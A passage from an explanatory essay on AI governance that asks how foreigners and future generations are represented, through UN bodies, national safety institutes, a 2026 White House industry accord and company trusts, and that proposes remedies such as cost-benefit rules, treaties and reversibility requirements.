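| OpenAI Foundation | Directors, many of whom also sit on the company's board | Anyone whom the public elected | All of humanity | Its safety committee can halt a release |

The bodies that best represent distant people have the least power. Every UN member state can speak at the Global Dialogue, but the dialogue can't delay an AI system. The scientific panel can warn governments about a danger, but under the 2025 General Assembly resolution that created it, it may not prescribe policies. Neither body covers military AI, which could matter a great deal to people in countries that might be attacked.

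The scientific panel could still be useful. If forty scientists from many countries agree on how dangerous a kind of AI system is, a minister in Kenya no longer has to rely on an American company's account. She can then argue about what to do instead of whose facts to believe.

The British government founded AISI in 2023 with the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The American government, by contrast, told its own institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology when it renamed it CAISI in 2025. CAISI might therefore oppose a Brazilian regulator who wanted stricter tests for an American chatbot.

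Testing institutes from several countries also work together through an international network that began in 2024. Kenya was the only African country among its ten founding members, and neither China nor any Latin American country was included. Countries outside the network could read what it published but could not help choose what it tested.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the companies agreed voluntarily to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can break into hospital computers. Under the accord:

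1. The company's controls should detect the problem during training or use.
2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problem.
3. An outside auditor should assess the controls independently.
4. A committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as hoping to build a positive future "for the American people and the world", a phrase that includes non-voters. But the dangers they name are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems, all of which threaten present voters. The four commitments don't mention dangers that would mostly harm later generations, such as an AI system that helps a government stay in power permanently.

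Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, which gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. The companies will also help write the tests they have to pass, because they will meet to agree on standards.

The accord could still make people safer. Six competitors have promised the same things in public, so a company that drops its audits will have to explain why. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

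Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Religious organisations or public interest groups may raise the interests of people abroad or people not yet born, but no group on the list is assigned to represent them.

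### Trustees inside the companies

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing in the table to a trustee for future people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees can't profit from Anthropic's success and have the right to elect a majority of its directors.

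If the company wanted to release a dangerous system early to beat a competitor, the trustees could not order it to wait, but they could elect directors who would. This takes time, and it works only if the trustees learn about the danger before the release.

The trustees also choose their own successors, so neither voters nor foreigners can remove them. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Walker's office has a similar weakness, because the Senedd could abolish it.

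The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI and appoints its directors. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments on safety. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a system or halt its release, a power that none of the public bodies in the table has.

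However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Directors who have approved a product's sales plan for the company may find it hard to block that product for the foundation. The phrase "all of humanity" is also too broad to settle disagreements between generations about when to launch a system.

### Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Several possible causes of low spending on AI safety have little to do with future people's lack of a vote, and a trustee would do little about them. Whoever designs a remedy should first decide which cause it is meant to fix, then say in advance what would show that it isn't working.

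If officials ignore what voters would gain, a government could require a published cost-benefit analysis of its AI safety budget. American agencies already publish such analyses for major regulations, but Congress doesn't have to publish one when it sets a budget.

If Congress raised CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million, the extra $90 million would have to save about eight American lives on average to break even, valuing each life at $11.8 million. Against a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans, one year's extra money would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 43 million. An official could still believe that the money would achieve nothing, but would have to explain why in writing.

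The rule is failing if the analysis keeps showing large benefits and the budget stays the same. It is also failing if the estimates follow politics, for example if one administration puts the risk at 1% and the next puts it at 0.001% without new evidence. Even if the rule works, it will do little for refuges.

States that free-ride, each waiting for others to pay, need a treaty or a shared fund. Suppose a testing centre costs £90 million a year and is worth £40 million a year to each of three countries. None would build it alone, but all three gain if each pays £30 million. If their treaty takes effect only when all three sign, a country that stays out gets no centre, so each has a good reason to join.

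If a fourth country would benefit as much, its government would again be tempted to let the other three go ahead and to benefit without contributing. Requiring all four to sign would prevent this, but any one government could then hold out for concessions. The members could instead share test results only with countries that pay. If the fourth refused, its people would be less safe, though they may have had no say in the decision.

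A shared fund can grow without making anyone safer. If Britain pays £20 million into it and cuts AISI's budget by £20 million, Britain's total spending stays the same. The right measure is therefore members' total spending, including their national budgets. If the treaty limits how fast members may develop AI, it is failing when their companies move large training projects to countries that haven't signed, or when governments exempt their armed forces.

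People in other countries who have no say in AI governance need seats on the bodies that make decisions. A Malawian member of a testing centre's board, for example, could ask it to check whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Chichewa, which many Malawians speak but a tester in London may never think of. The member would need technical staff and a vote on the centre's programme.

A better measure of success than attendance would be how many of the centre's tests began as requests from poorer countries, and how many of the problems those tests found were then fixed by companies. Delegates can make speeches for years without changing anything. If the list of tests looks the same five years after the new members arrive, the seats are not working. A survey could also show whether a delegate from a dictatorship wants what people in that country want.

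Some decisions about AI could bind later people, and this lock-in can happen without anyone voting for it. Suppose a government replaces the staff who assess disability claims with an AI system. In the first year, it could bring them back for £5 million. Fifteen years later, most of them have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and going back would cost £300 million. Preventing lock-in requires rules that keep decisions reversible, and perhaps a trustee to watch over them.

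A reversibility rule could require the department to publish every year what it would cost to go back, and to keep a small team that still assesses some claims by hand. Expiry dates, already suggested for treaties, could apply to laws that give AI systems new powers, but not to laws that protect elections from AI.

These rules are failing if the cost of going back rises each year and nobody responds, or if parliament renews every expiring law without a debate. The department would learn more from a drill than from a report. It could switch the system off for a week and check whether disabled people still got their money.

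A trustee could read the yearly figures and warn parliament while a change was still easy to make. To check her work, a critic could list her objections from the past five years and mark the harms that would fall mainly on people not yet born. If nearly all of her objections concerned things that present voters already complained about, she would be duplicating the work of ordinary politicians. Walker's call for a pause would get a mixed result on this test, because the carbon emissions would count as mainly harming future people but most of the local disruption would not.
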